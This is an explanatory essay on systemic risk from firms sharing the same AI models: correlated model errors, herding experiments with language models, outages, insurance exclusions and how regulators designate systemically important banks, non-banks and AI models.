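A shared system for approving payments could be far above that level, but a shared spelling checker would be well below it, since a thousand offices with the same typing mistake are hardly worse off than if each had a different one.

### Why each firm switches anyway

A manager who compares a 5 percent error rate with a 2 percent one has good reason to switch, and refusing would do very little to prevent a joint failure. If one firm keeps its old model, the other nine still fail together in 2 percent of cases. Even if five firms keep their old models, the five that share a model are enough to cause a joint failure. The chance of joint failure falls only when a sixth firm refuses to switch, and then it drops to about 0.5 percent. Each firm that refuses has an error rate two and a half times that of the firms that switch.

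The exposure is therefore structural as well as systemic. A supplier could prevent a faulty update by testing better, but no single customer can do much about the customers' shared dependence on that supplier.

Banks face the same problem when they diversify. Suppose two banks can invest in two assets. In a given year each asset has a 10 percent chance of losing half its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 80 percent, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 30 percent of its money. If each bank buys a different asset, each has a 12 percent chance of failing, and both fail together 1.4 percent of the time. If both banks split their money evenly between the two assets, each survives when one asset loses half its value and the other loses nothing, so its chance of failing drops to 5 percent. But the banks now hold the same assets and always fail together, so the chance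 that both fail rises from 1.4 to 5 percent.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied this conflict with a model in which the cost to society can grow faster than the number of failed banks. Each bank is safest when it spreads its money as widely as possible, but if all of them do so, their holdings become identical. When multiple failures are costly enough, a regulator would prefer the banks to diversify differently from one another, even though some would then be more likely to fail. The regulator's dilemma is how far to make individual banks less safe to protect the system.

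The ecologist Robert May, one of the paper's co-authors, made a broader version of the argument with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Their *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) argues that banks had grown more alike before the 2008 crisis as they diversified into the same businesses and managed risk in the same ways. It compares the financial system to an ecosystem, where a lack of variety can leave every member open to the same threat. In a comment that *Nature* published with the article, the physicist Neil Johnson warned against basing policy on such analogies. The arithmetic of the two banks doesn't depend on the ecology, but it does require an estimate of how much worse a double failure is than two separate ones, and we can't get that estimate from an analogy.

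Sharing a model can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, human judgement. If both use the algorithm and it underrates a strong applicant, both overlook that person, whereas an independent opinion might have caught the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can end up with worse employees overall when both use the algorithm, even though it is the better choice for either firm alone. As with the ten payment firms, each firm may still prefer the algorithm whatever the other does.

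### How different are different models?

The ten-firm example assumes that separate models make unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

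When both models in a pair were wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 percent of the time. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

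Random guessing is a weak benchmark because exam writers deliberately make some wrong answers tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, but they did not test whether people who got the same questions wrong would also have chosen the same wrong answers. Their main measure also omits how often two models are wrong about the same case, which the ten-firm calculation needs.

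An analyst can measure how often two models fail together by giving both the same cases. If each errs on 5 percent of them and the errors are unrelated, both should err on about 0.25 percent. If both err on 3 percent, joint failures are twelve times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated, and the second model offers much less protection than it seems to. The data often exist already, since leaderboards put the same questions to many models. Kim and colleagues urge the people who run leaderboards to track these correlations.

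A shared model also adds less risk if the separate models it replaces already make correlated errors. Suppose that 1 percent of the ten firms' cases are so hard that every model fails, and that each model makes enough other, unrelated mistakes to bring its error rate to 5 percent. Ten separate models would then all fail together in about 1 percent of cases. Switching to a shared model that errs in 2 percent of cases would roughly double the chance of a complete failure, whereas with independent errors that chance would have started near zero.

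Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which firms ranked real résumés using 20 language models. In the first test, every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 human recruiters would probably have rejected many of the same people.

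The second test allowed each firm to hire one person and each applicant to take one job. Its results were less favourable to diversity:

- Firms did worst, among the markets that used language models, when all of them used the same randomly chosen model. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's prediction.
- Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.
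- Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the people it favoured received several offers and could choose.
- Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.

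A regulator who required every employer to use a different model might therefore make hiring worse. The case for variety is stronger where simultaneous failures do extra damage, as in payments or power supply, than where the main concern is the average quality of many separate decisions.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

In financial markets, the fear is that AI systems will all sell at once. This could happen through herding, in which investors ignore what they know and copy others. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for herding by repeating a laboratory experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about whether an asset's value is high or low, sees how earlier traders have acted, and decides what to do.

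Hansen and Lee gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the professionals and averaged the results. They call a decision rational if it follows the private clue.

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that ignored the private clue because of other people's trades | 0–9% | About 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models ignored their clue, they traded against the market trend. Hansen and Lee see this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. They also found that the models relied too heavily on their own clues, since other people's trades can contain useful information. With extra guidance on maximising profit, the models took other trades into account when this was profitable, but they remained reluctant to join a herd.

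These results don't show that AI traders will act independently. Suppose a hundred investment funds ask the same model to interpret a central bank's announcement. Each fund trusts its own analysis and ignores the other funds' trades, so none is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. But all hundred receive much the same analysis, and all sell. Hansen and Lee say that this problem, model monoculture, is not the focus of their work. In slides on the research, Lee (2026) lists it separately from herding as a possible cause of correlated trading, along with collusion and market concentration.

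Another of their tests suggests what such a shared weakness might look like. The original experiment used neutral colours for the private clues. When Hansen and Lee used green for a clue that the asset was valuable and red for the opposite, the models did about as well as before. When they swapped the two colours, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models had apparently learned the human association of red with bad. A careless label in a widely used data feed could therefore mislead many traders in the same way, even if no trader copied another.

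The risk of simultaneous failure also depends on the type of AI. In simulations that the ECB, the euro area's central bank, described in May 2026, algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to sudden behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models in the same environment were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. That variety makes a simultaneous rush less likely, but it also makes the models' behaviour harder for supervisors to anticipate.

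The Bank of England is examining the question more directly. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), it told the committee that its tests would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse. In June it joined the BIS and Germany's central bank in *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), in which language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project's aims include comparing the models with traders that follow fixed rules, finding out what makes their behaviour correlated, and testing whether they amplify stress.

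Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech later that month that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if they have drifted from their original objectives (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The evidence she cited suggested that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

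An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, found that agents were already common in financial firms but rarely had much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions people controlled, 46 percent used agents that could act within set limits, 22 percent had given agents conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had given them broad autonomy. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one worked as intended, but judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. The warning is therefore about what could happen as firms give agents more authority, not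 about herding the Bank has already seen.

### From features of AI to sources of financial risk

Shared models are only one way AI could expose many firms to the same shock. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, starts from five sources of systemic risk in finance: liquidity mismatch, which makes bank runs possible because money can be withdrawn faster than assets can be sold; common exposures, its term for correlated exposures; interconnectedness, the links that carry contagion; lack of substitutability, when a critical service has very few suppliers; and leverage, heavy borrowing that magnifies booms and busts.

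They then go through 11 existing features of AI, and two that might appear in future, and ask which of the five sources each feature could create or make worse. The two possible future features are loss of human control over AI and complete human reliance on it. These are some of the results:

| Feature of AI | What could go wrong | Sources of risk affected |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of monitoring | Firms and supervisors cannot see who depends on what until a crisis | All five |
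| Few providers | Many firms depend on a provider that would be costly to replace | Four |
| Similar models | Firms react to news in the same way, or one flaw affects all of them | Four |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling puts a widely used AI provider out of action | Lack of substitutability |
| Inscrutability | Users discover a flaw and rush to undo the investments it influenced | Liquidity mismatches |

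All but two of the features contribute to common exposures. Cecchetti and colleagues divide these exposures into those with interconnectedness and those without, and contagion models miss the second kind. They warn that traditional stress tests, which are based on what banks owe each other, do not capture many institutions failing at once when they use the same flawed model.

A common exposure can be legal rather than technical. If a court ordered an AI company to withdraw a model because of how the company had obtained its training data, every customer would lose the model on the same day, even though it worked perfectly. An analyst who looked only for bugs would miss this exposure.

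Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that uniformity in finance is older than AI. Bankers learn the same financial theory from the same textbooks, and four companies supply more than half the market for financial risk management systems. Banks, like separate models, are therefore less independent than they look, and it is useful to compare the uniformity AI would add with the uniformity that already exists.

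The mapping relies on expert judgement and shows whether a feature could affect a source of risk, but not how likely or serious the effect would be. As Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that contributes to two sources could be more dangerous than one that contributes to four. The mapping is also little help in setting priorities for common exposures, because nearly every feature contributes to them. In a shorter version with the same title, published in January 2026, Cecchetti and colleagues singled out five features: few providers, similar models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust, and speed.

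### A common cause and a cluster of outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers and kept them from restarting properly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

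The failures had a common cause, since the same file crashed all the machines. Computers escaped if they ran Apple's or Linux operating systems or were switched off during those 78 minutes. A hospital and an airline that had no dealings could fail within minutes of each other. Some harm then spread through links, as when cancelled flights left crews and aircraft in the wrong places. Sending the update to a small group of customers first would probably have prevented most of the initial failures, while separating the victims from one another would not have prevented them.

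Cecchetti and colleagues use the CrowdStrike outage to illustrate a lack of substitutes. That is only partly right, because CrowdStrike had competitors and most Windows computers did not run its software. But its customers could not switch to a competitor in the middle of the crisis. When checking for correlated exposure, it is therefore more useful to ask how quickly users could change suppliers than to count the suppliers.

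The outages of November 2026 are harder to interpret. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, 2026).

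Whether five prominent failures in a week could plausibly be a coincidence depends on how common such failures are. If they happened independently at an average of one a week, a week with five or more would occur about once every five years. At an average of two a week, it would occur two or three times a year. People also tend to notice a cluster first and decide afterwards which events belong to it, which makes coincidences look more remarkable than they are.

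One possible connection is software patching. AI has been finding security flaws quickly, and organisations are hurrying to fix them with patches that can themselves cause failures. Breeden had warned of this in June and said authorities should consider simultaneous disruption at several firms more likely than before. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the National Security Agency's outage, but Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

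Even if patching contributed to several of the outages, the cause would differ from that of the CrowdStrike outage. A rush to patch makes failures more likely at many organisations, but each organisation still fails because of its own patch. More careful testing at one of them would prevent its outage but not the others. The public evidence on the November outages doesn't establish a common cause, which would require identifying a component or event that the failures shared and showing that they would not have happened without it.

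### Why insurers exclude these losses

Insurance works well when losses are numerous and unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2 percent chance in any year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year. The chance of more than 40 is below one in 10,000, so $40 million would almost certainly cover a year's claims.

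If all 1,000 firms instead use the same model and fail together, the average cost is still $20 million a year, but in 98 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other two there are 1,000. The insurer needs $1 billion to be sure of paying, 25 times as much as before. Signing up more customers makes independent losses more predictable, but here it only makes the bad year worse. Raising premiums slightly would not help much, since the bad year might come before the extra money has built up.

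Insurers therefore try to limit or exclude losses that could hit many customers at once. Cyber insurance policies commonly exclude failures of shared infrastructure, such as the power grid or the internet. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers that their standalone cyber policies must exclude catastrophic losses from state-backed attacks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026.

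Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the insurance industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI badly, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Other reasons for the exclusions are that insurers have little past data for estimating how often AI will cause losses, and that courts have yet to settle who is liable for many of them.

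Insurers can sometimes cover a shock that hits many customers at once. Many policies covered the CrowdStrike outage, but often with payout limits and waiting periods of several hours before cover began. Parametrix, a company that models such losses, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. The insurers could cope partly because their customers bore most of the cost.

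To keep its cover within safe limits, an insurer has to know which dependencies its customers share, including the models their suppliers use. If it can't find out, it may exclude all AI losses, even the independent ones it could have insured. It then has no reason to offer a lower premium to a firm that keeps a backup model ready, so firms lose a possible reward for caution.

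## Choosing whom the rules should bind: size, importance and too big to fail

When insurers refuse to cover a loss, someone else has to bear it, and if the loss is large enough, that may be the government. A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much harm that people expect a government to rescue it. Regulators who want to avoid such rescues must first decide which firms to place under stricter rules, which is called designation. Supervisors of the largest banks rely mainly on a score. American authorities have judged other financial firms case by case, and the EU's digital laws use computing power and numbers of users as criteria.

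### What an expected rescue does

The phrase "too big to fail" became common after 1984, when the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank. The official in charge of supervising national banks told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that shares in the banks thought to be covered rose on the news.

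The expectation of a government rescue is enough to lower the interest that lenders charge a bank. Suppose investors lend a bank 100 for a year, and there is a 5 percent chance that it will fail and lose 40 percent of their money. They need an extra 2 in interest to cover the average loss. If they think the government would prevent their losses in three out of four failures, they need only 0.5. The bank can use the 1.5 it saves to undercut smaller competitors and grow, which makes a rescue even more likely.

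The bank also has less reason to be careful. If it doubles its chance of failure to 10 percent, lenders who expect no rescue will charge another 2, but those who expect one will charge only another 0.5. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets out its method in the rulebook chapter *Global systemically important banks*. The chapter gives two reasons for treating the largest banks differently, this moral hazard and the externality that their failure would create.

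Few lenders would believe a government that promised never to rescue a firm, because when a huge firm runs out of money, a rescue usually looks cheaper than a collapse. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, then rescued the insurer AIG one day later.

### How supervisors score the largest banks

The Basel method measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. It deliberately ignores how likely the bank is to fail. It has five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score:

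| Category | What supervisors count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly replace a very large one |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Many countries have to coordinate when the bank fails |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities issued | Losses can spread along these links |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, securities issues arranged, trading | Customers may have nowhere else to go |
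| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale | A complex bank takes longer to wind down |

Supervisors score each bank on 13 indicators. For each indicator, they divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 basis points. They average the indicators within each category, giving two of the substitutability indicators half weight, and then average the five category scores.

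For example, La Banque Postale, a French bank, had exposures of €675 billion at the end of 2024, according to the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2025). The Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, gives a total of €112,282 billion for the sample, so the bank's size score is 60.

Its complexity score is higher, at 111, which is the average of three scores. The bank got 306 points for holding €23.1 billion of the €756 billion in assets that are hardest to value, 22 for securities and 6 for derivatives. Much of the €23.1 billion probably comes from CNP Assurances, the large life insurer it owns, because the method includes insurance subsidiaries when counting these assets.

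| Category | La Banque Postale's score |
|---|---|
| Size | 60 |
| Cross-border activity | 9 |
| Interconnectedness | 65 |
| Substitutability | 1 |
| Complexity | 111 |
| **Average** | **49** |

La Banque Postale is not a globally important bank, because its score would have to be more than two and a half times as high to reach the cut-off of 130.

Banks above the cut-off must hold extra capital, measured as a percentage of their assets after weighting for risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the list each year. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used the same end-2024 data as this example. The latest list came out on 25 November 2026, and the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), reported how many banks were in each band:

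| Band | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

A bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets must hold another €5 billion of capital if it moves from band 2 to band 3. BNP Paribas made that move in 2026, while the Japanese bank MUFG dropped from band 2 to band 1. The top band is empty by design. If a bank enters it, the committee will add another above it, so that growing further always requires more capital.

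Supervisors can override the score, but only with a strong argument. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger argument to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. This guards against governments favouring their own banks.

The score has weaknesses that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. It measures each bank's share of the sample total, so if every bank doubled its lending to the same property developers, no score would change. It also does not measure how similar banks' holdings are, so it largely misses correlated exposure. The interconnectedness indicators add up what a bank owes and is owed but do not record who lends to whom, which Acemoglu and colleagues showed can determine how far a failure spreads. Banks can also lower their scores by trimming their activity just before the year-end reporting date. In March 2024 the Basel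 Committee proposed using averages over the year to make this harder.

### Four American designations and how they ended

Insurers and other non-banks can also endanger the financial system, as AIG had shown. In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten American financial stability. Doing so requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The law lists ten factors for the council to consider but has no formula for combining them.

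The council has used this power on four companies. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* describes how each designation ended:

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, a lender | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold $272 billion of assets since 2012 |
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | Its assets had fallen from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016 |
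| Prudential, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | It had grown, but had less debt and owed less to the biggest banks |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016, by court order | A judge found the council's reasoning unlawful |

When GE Capital left the list, the U.S. Treasury called designation a "two-way process", in which a company can be released if it becomes less dangerous. The record only partly supports this. Before the council designated them, GE Capital had begun selling assets and AIG had done most of its shrinking. Prudential was released without any large restructuring.

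The MetLife case shows how hard it is to defend a designation that rests on judgement. The council's staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it before the council voted 9–1 to designate it. A federal district court nevertheless struck down the decision on two grounds in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

The first ground was that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. In 2012 it had said it would look at how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, using measures such as debt and reliance on short-term funding. With MetLife it assumed the distress and asked only what would follow. It had also said that a threat to financial stability meant significant damage to the wider economy, but it did not apply that standard. The second ground was that the council had refused to consider what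 designation would cost MetLife. Nobody could have calculated the full cost, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for designated insurers.

Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that it did too much business abroad to be eligible for designation, and she did not find that the company was safe. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on whether the council must weigh costs.

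The council has since rewritten its guidance to suit successive administrations. Its latest proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would bring back most of the 2019 version:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the council try to deal with risky activities before designating a firm? | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does it assess how likely the firm is to get into trouble? | Yes, according to Collyer | Yes | No | Yes |
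| Must the benefits justify the costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much harm counts as a threat? | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The American and Basel approaches differ in the second row. A cost-benefit test requires an estimate of how likely a firm is to fail. If a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and designation would cut the chance of failure from 0.2 percent a year to 0.1 percent, the benefit is worth $500 million a year. If the chance starts at only 0.02 percent, halving it is worth $50 million a year, which may be less than the rules cost. The Basel supervisors' approach avoids estimating such small probabilities, which is an advantage because firms often look safe until shortly before they fail. The 2026 proposal acknowledges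 that failures are unpredictable and would not require the council to find that distress is reasonably likely.

Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other campaign groups joined, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate firms that endanger financial stability. Designation had already fallen out of use. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the regulators' inspectors general, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because the council had not selected any company to consider. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting said the new guidance was still unfinished, and Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reported no decision on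 it in September.

This power would not apply to most AI developers, because it covers only companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85 percent of their assets tied to them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, which made it far too small for the Basel list. Its assets came to roughly 0.19 percent of the exposures in that year's sample, so if it had held the same share in every category, it would have scored 19. It was also outside the strictest American tiers. In 2018, Congress had raised the threshold at which the toughest rules apply automatically to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still impose some of them on smaller banks.

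Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed. On 9 March 2023, a day after the bank announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The next morning they asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank.

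American law normally requires the deposit insurer to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which at Silicon Valley Bank would have meant losses for uninsured depositors. Over the weekend after the bank failed in March 2023, the authorities invoked a systemic risk exception and protected every depositor there and at the smaller Signature Bank, though shareholders got nothing.

The authorities worried less about what Silicon Valley Bank owed to other banks than about runs elsewhere. Many banks held bonds that had lost value, and customers of any bank with large uninsured deposits might have run. Kaufman and Scott called this a reassessment shock, and a bank's size is a poor guide to whether its failure could start one. Similarly, if a medium-sized AI supplier's model turned out to have a hidden flaw, users might also stop trusting models that other companies had built in the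 same way.

A lower size threshold would have put Silicon Valley Bank under stricter rules, but it would also have covered many banks that were not in danger. A rule aimed at banks that combined uninsured deposits with long-term bonds would have addressed the problem more directly. The rescue may also have extended moral hazard to other mid-sized banks, since their large depositors can now hope for the same treatment.

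### Thresholds in the EU's digital laws

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, as the Act defines it, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a rough measure of how capable the model is. A developer whose model reaches this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

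The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters (the internal values a model learns in training), the training data, capability test results, and how many people use the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

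Computing power is a practical criterion because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so the rules can apply before anyone is harmed. But the link between computing power and capability keeps changing. Hacker and colleagues note that more efficient training and new methods had weakened the threshold before officials had properly put it into practice, and that its revision is already under discussion. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that more than 30 models had passed the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a limit meant for the most advanced models covers more and more ordinary ones.

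The Digital Services Act instead measures size by number of users. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In April 2023 the Commission designated the first 19 services, including Google Search, Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Wikipedia. It later added others, such as the shopping sites Temu and Shein.

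Even a simple count can be disputed. The online fashion shop Zalando is a platform under the law because it carries goods from outside sellers, and it argued that only some of its visitors saw those goods. It could not tell them apart from other visitors, so the Commission counted all 83 million. The EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025. Zalando could contest little besides the number, whereas MetLife won because the American council had to justify a complicated judgement.

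Both laws may cover the same AI product for different reasons. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission said it would assess whether to designate it. User numbers are a good measure of how many people a false or harmful answer could reach, but not of what a determined criminal could do with the underlying model.

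### Critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have begun to designate technology companies too. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, the three European financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers whose breakdown could disrupt finance. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, whether they use the supplier for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria are much closer to the Basel categories than to the AI Act's threshold.

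The authorities published their first list of 19 companies in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data providers Bloomberg and LSEG, and consultancies such as Accenture. No company on the list had developing AI models as its main business, although the large cloud companies also sell access to such models.

Britain took longer. Nine years passed between first monitoring the risk from outside suppliers and first designating any, a long time when banks can change their AI suppliers in months. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began the monitoring in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that direct oversight might be needed (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed a law allowing such oversight in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that the Treasury named the first four suppliers in 2026, after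 a cloud outage in October 2025 had affected many financial firms and a parliamentary committee had reported on AI in finance.

| Regime | What it looks at | Threshold | Designated or covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel method | Shares of global banking activity | 130 points | 29 banks in 2026 |
| US non-banks | Threat to financial stability | Judgement | Four companies, none still designated |
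| AI Act | Capabilities, mainly through training computation | 10²⁵ calculations, or a Commission decision | Over 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, as Epoch AI estimated |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | 19 services in the first round, more since |
| EU critical suppliers | Financial firms' dependence on the supplier | Mainly judgement, with some indicators | 19 companies in the first list |
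| UK critical suppliers | Financial firms' dependence on the supplier | Judgement | Four companies |

### One AI supplier, two answers

Suppose a company called Tollgate sells an AI model that checks bank payments for fraud and can also answer questions and draft reports. The model has 20 billion parameters, and Tollgate trained it on 8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total is about 10²⁴ (6 × 20 billion × 8 trillion), a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Tollgate has 300 customers, far fewer than the 10,000 businesses needed for the other presumption, so neither presumption applies.

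A score in the Basel style looks very different. The measures below are adapted to AI suppliers, and the shares are invented:

| Basel category | Adapted measure | Tollgate's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Banks' total spending on AI | 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Spending by banks outside their AI supplier's home country | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Connections between AI suppliers' systems | 5% | 500 |
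| Substitutability | Payments that AI checks before approval | 40% | 500 (capped) |
| Complexity | Custom software that banks would have to rebuild | 3% | 300 |
| **Average** | | | **360** |

A bank with 360 points would be in band 3, alongside Citigroup and HSBC. That does not make Tollgate as dangerous as Citigroup, because the Basel Committee chose its cut-off for banks. But the score does reflect that two-fifths of payment checks depend on one small company, which the AI Act's threshold does not capture.

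The score even understates this, because Tollgate's 40 percent share should earn 4,000 points for substitutability, but the Basel rules cap that category at 500. The committee introduced the cap because banks that dominated payments or looked after clients' assets were scoring higher than it intended. A supplier that checked only 5 percent of payments would get the same 500 points. Without the cap, Tollgate would score 1,060 overall. A regulator of AI suppliers would probably want to drop the cap, since the lack of a substitute is the main danger.

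The result also depends on which system the regulator wants to protect. Suppose it compares Tollgate with AI suppliers to the whole economy, and banking accounts for a twentieth of each total. Tollgate's share of each total then falls to a twentieth of its previous size, and its score drops to 53, well below the cut-off, even though the company may be critical to banks.

A laboratory might train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations but let only a few hundred researchers use it. The model would be at five times the AI Act's threshold, yet the laboratory would score close to zero on the Basel measures. Both results are valid because the measures suit different risks. Capability matters more than market share if the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, since one user may be enough. The risk that payments will stop depends instead on how many rely on the model and how fast they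 could switch.

The EU and UK regimes for critical suppliers would be the most natural way to designate Tollgate. They would not apply if its customers were hospitals or power companies, although losing Tollgate might harm those customers just as much.

### Are AI companies becoming too big to fail?

The question became a public argument in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance the company's chips and data centres. Friar soon withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not asking for a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. Sacks argued that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

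Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company should be allowed to fail if it made bad decisions, and wrote that it neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He explained that people were asking because OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, while it expected to end 2025 with annual revenue of more than $20 billion.

In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Altman to ask about these commitments and the possibility of a government rescue. By July the US stability council had an AI working group, and its quarterly review of financial risks covered AI's possible effects on capital markets. These steps show official interest, but not a plan to rescue or designate anyone.

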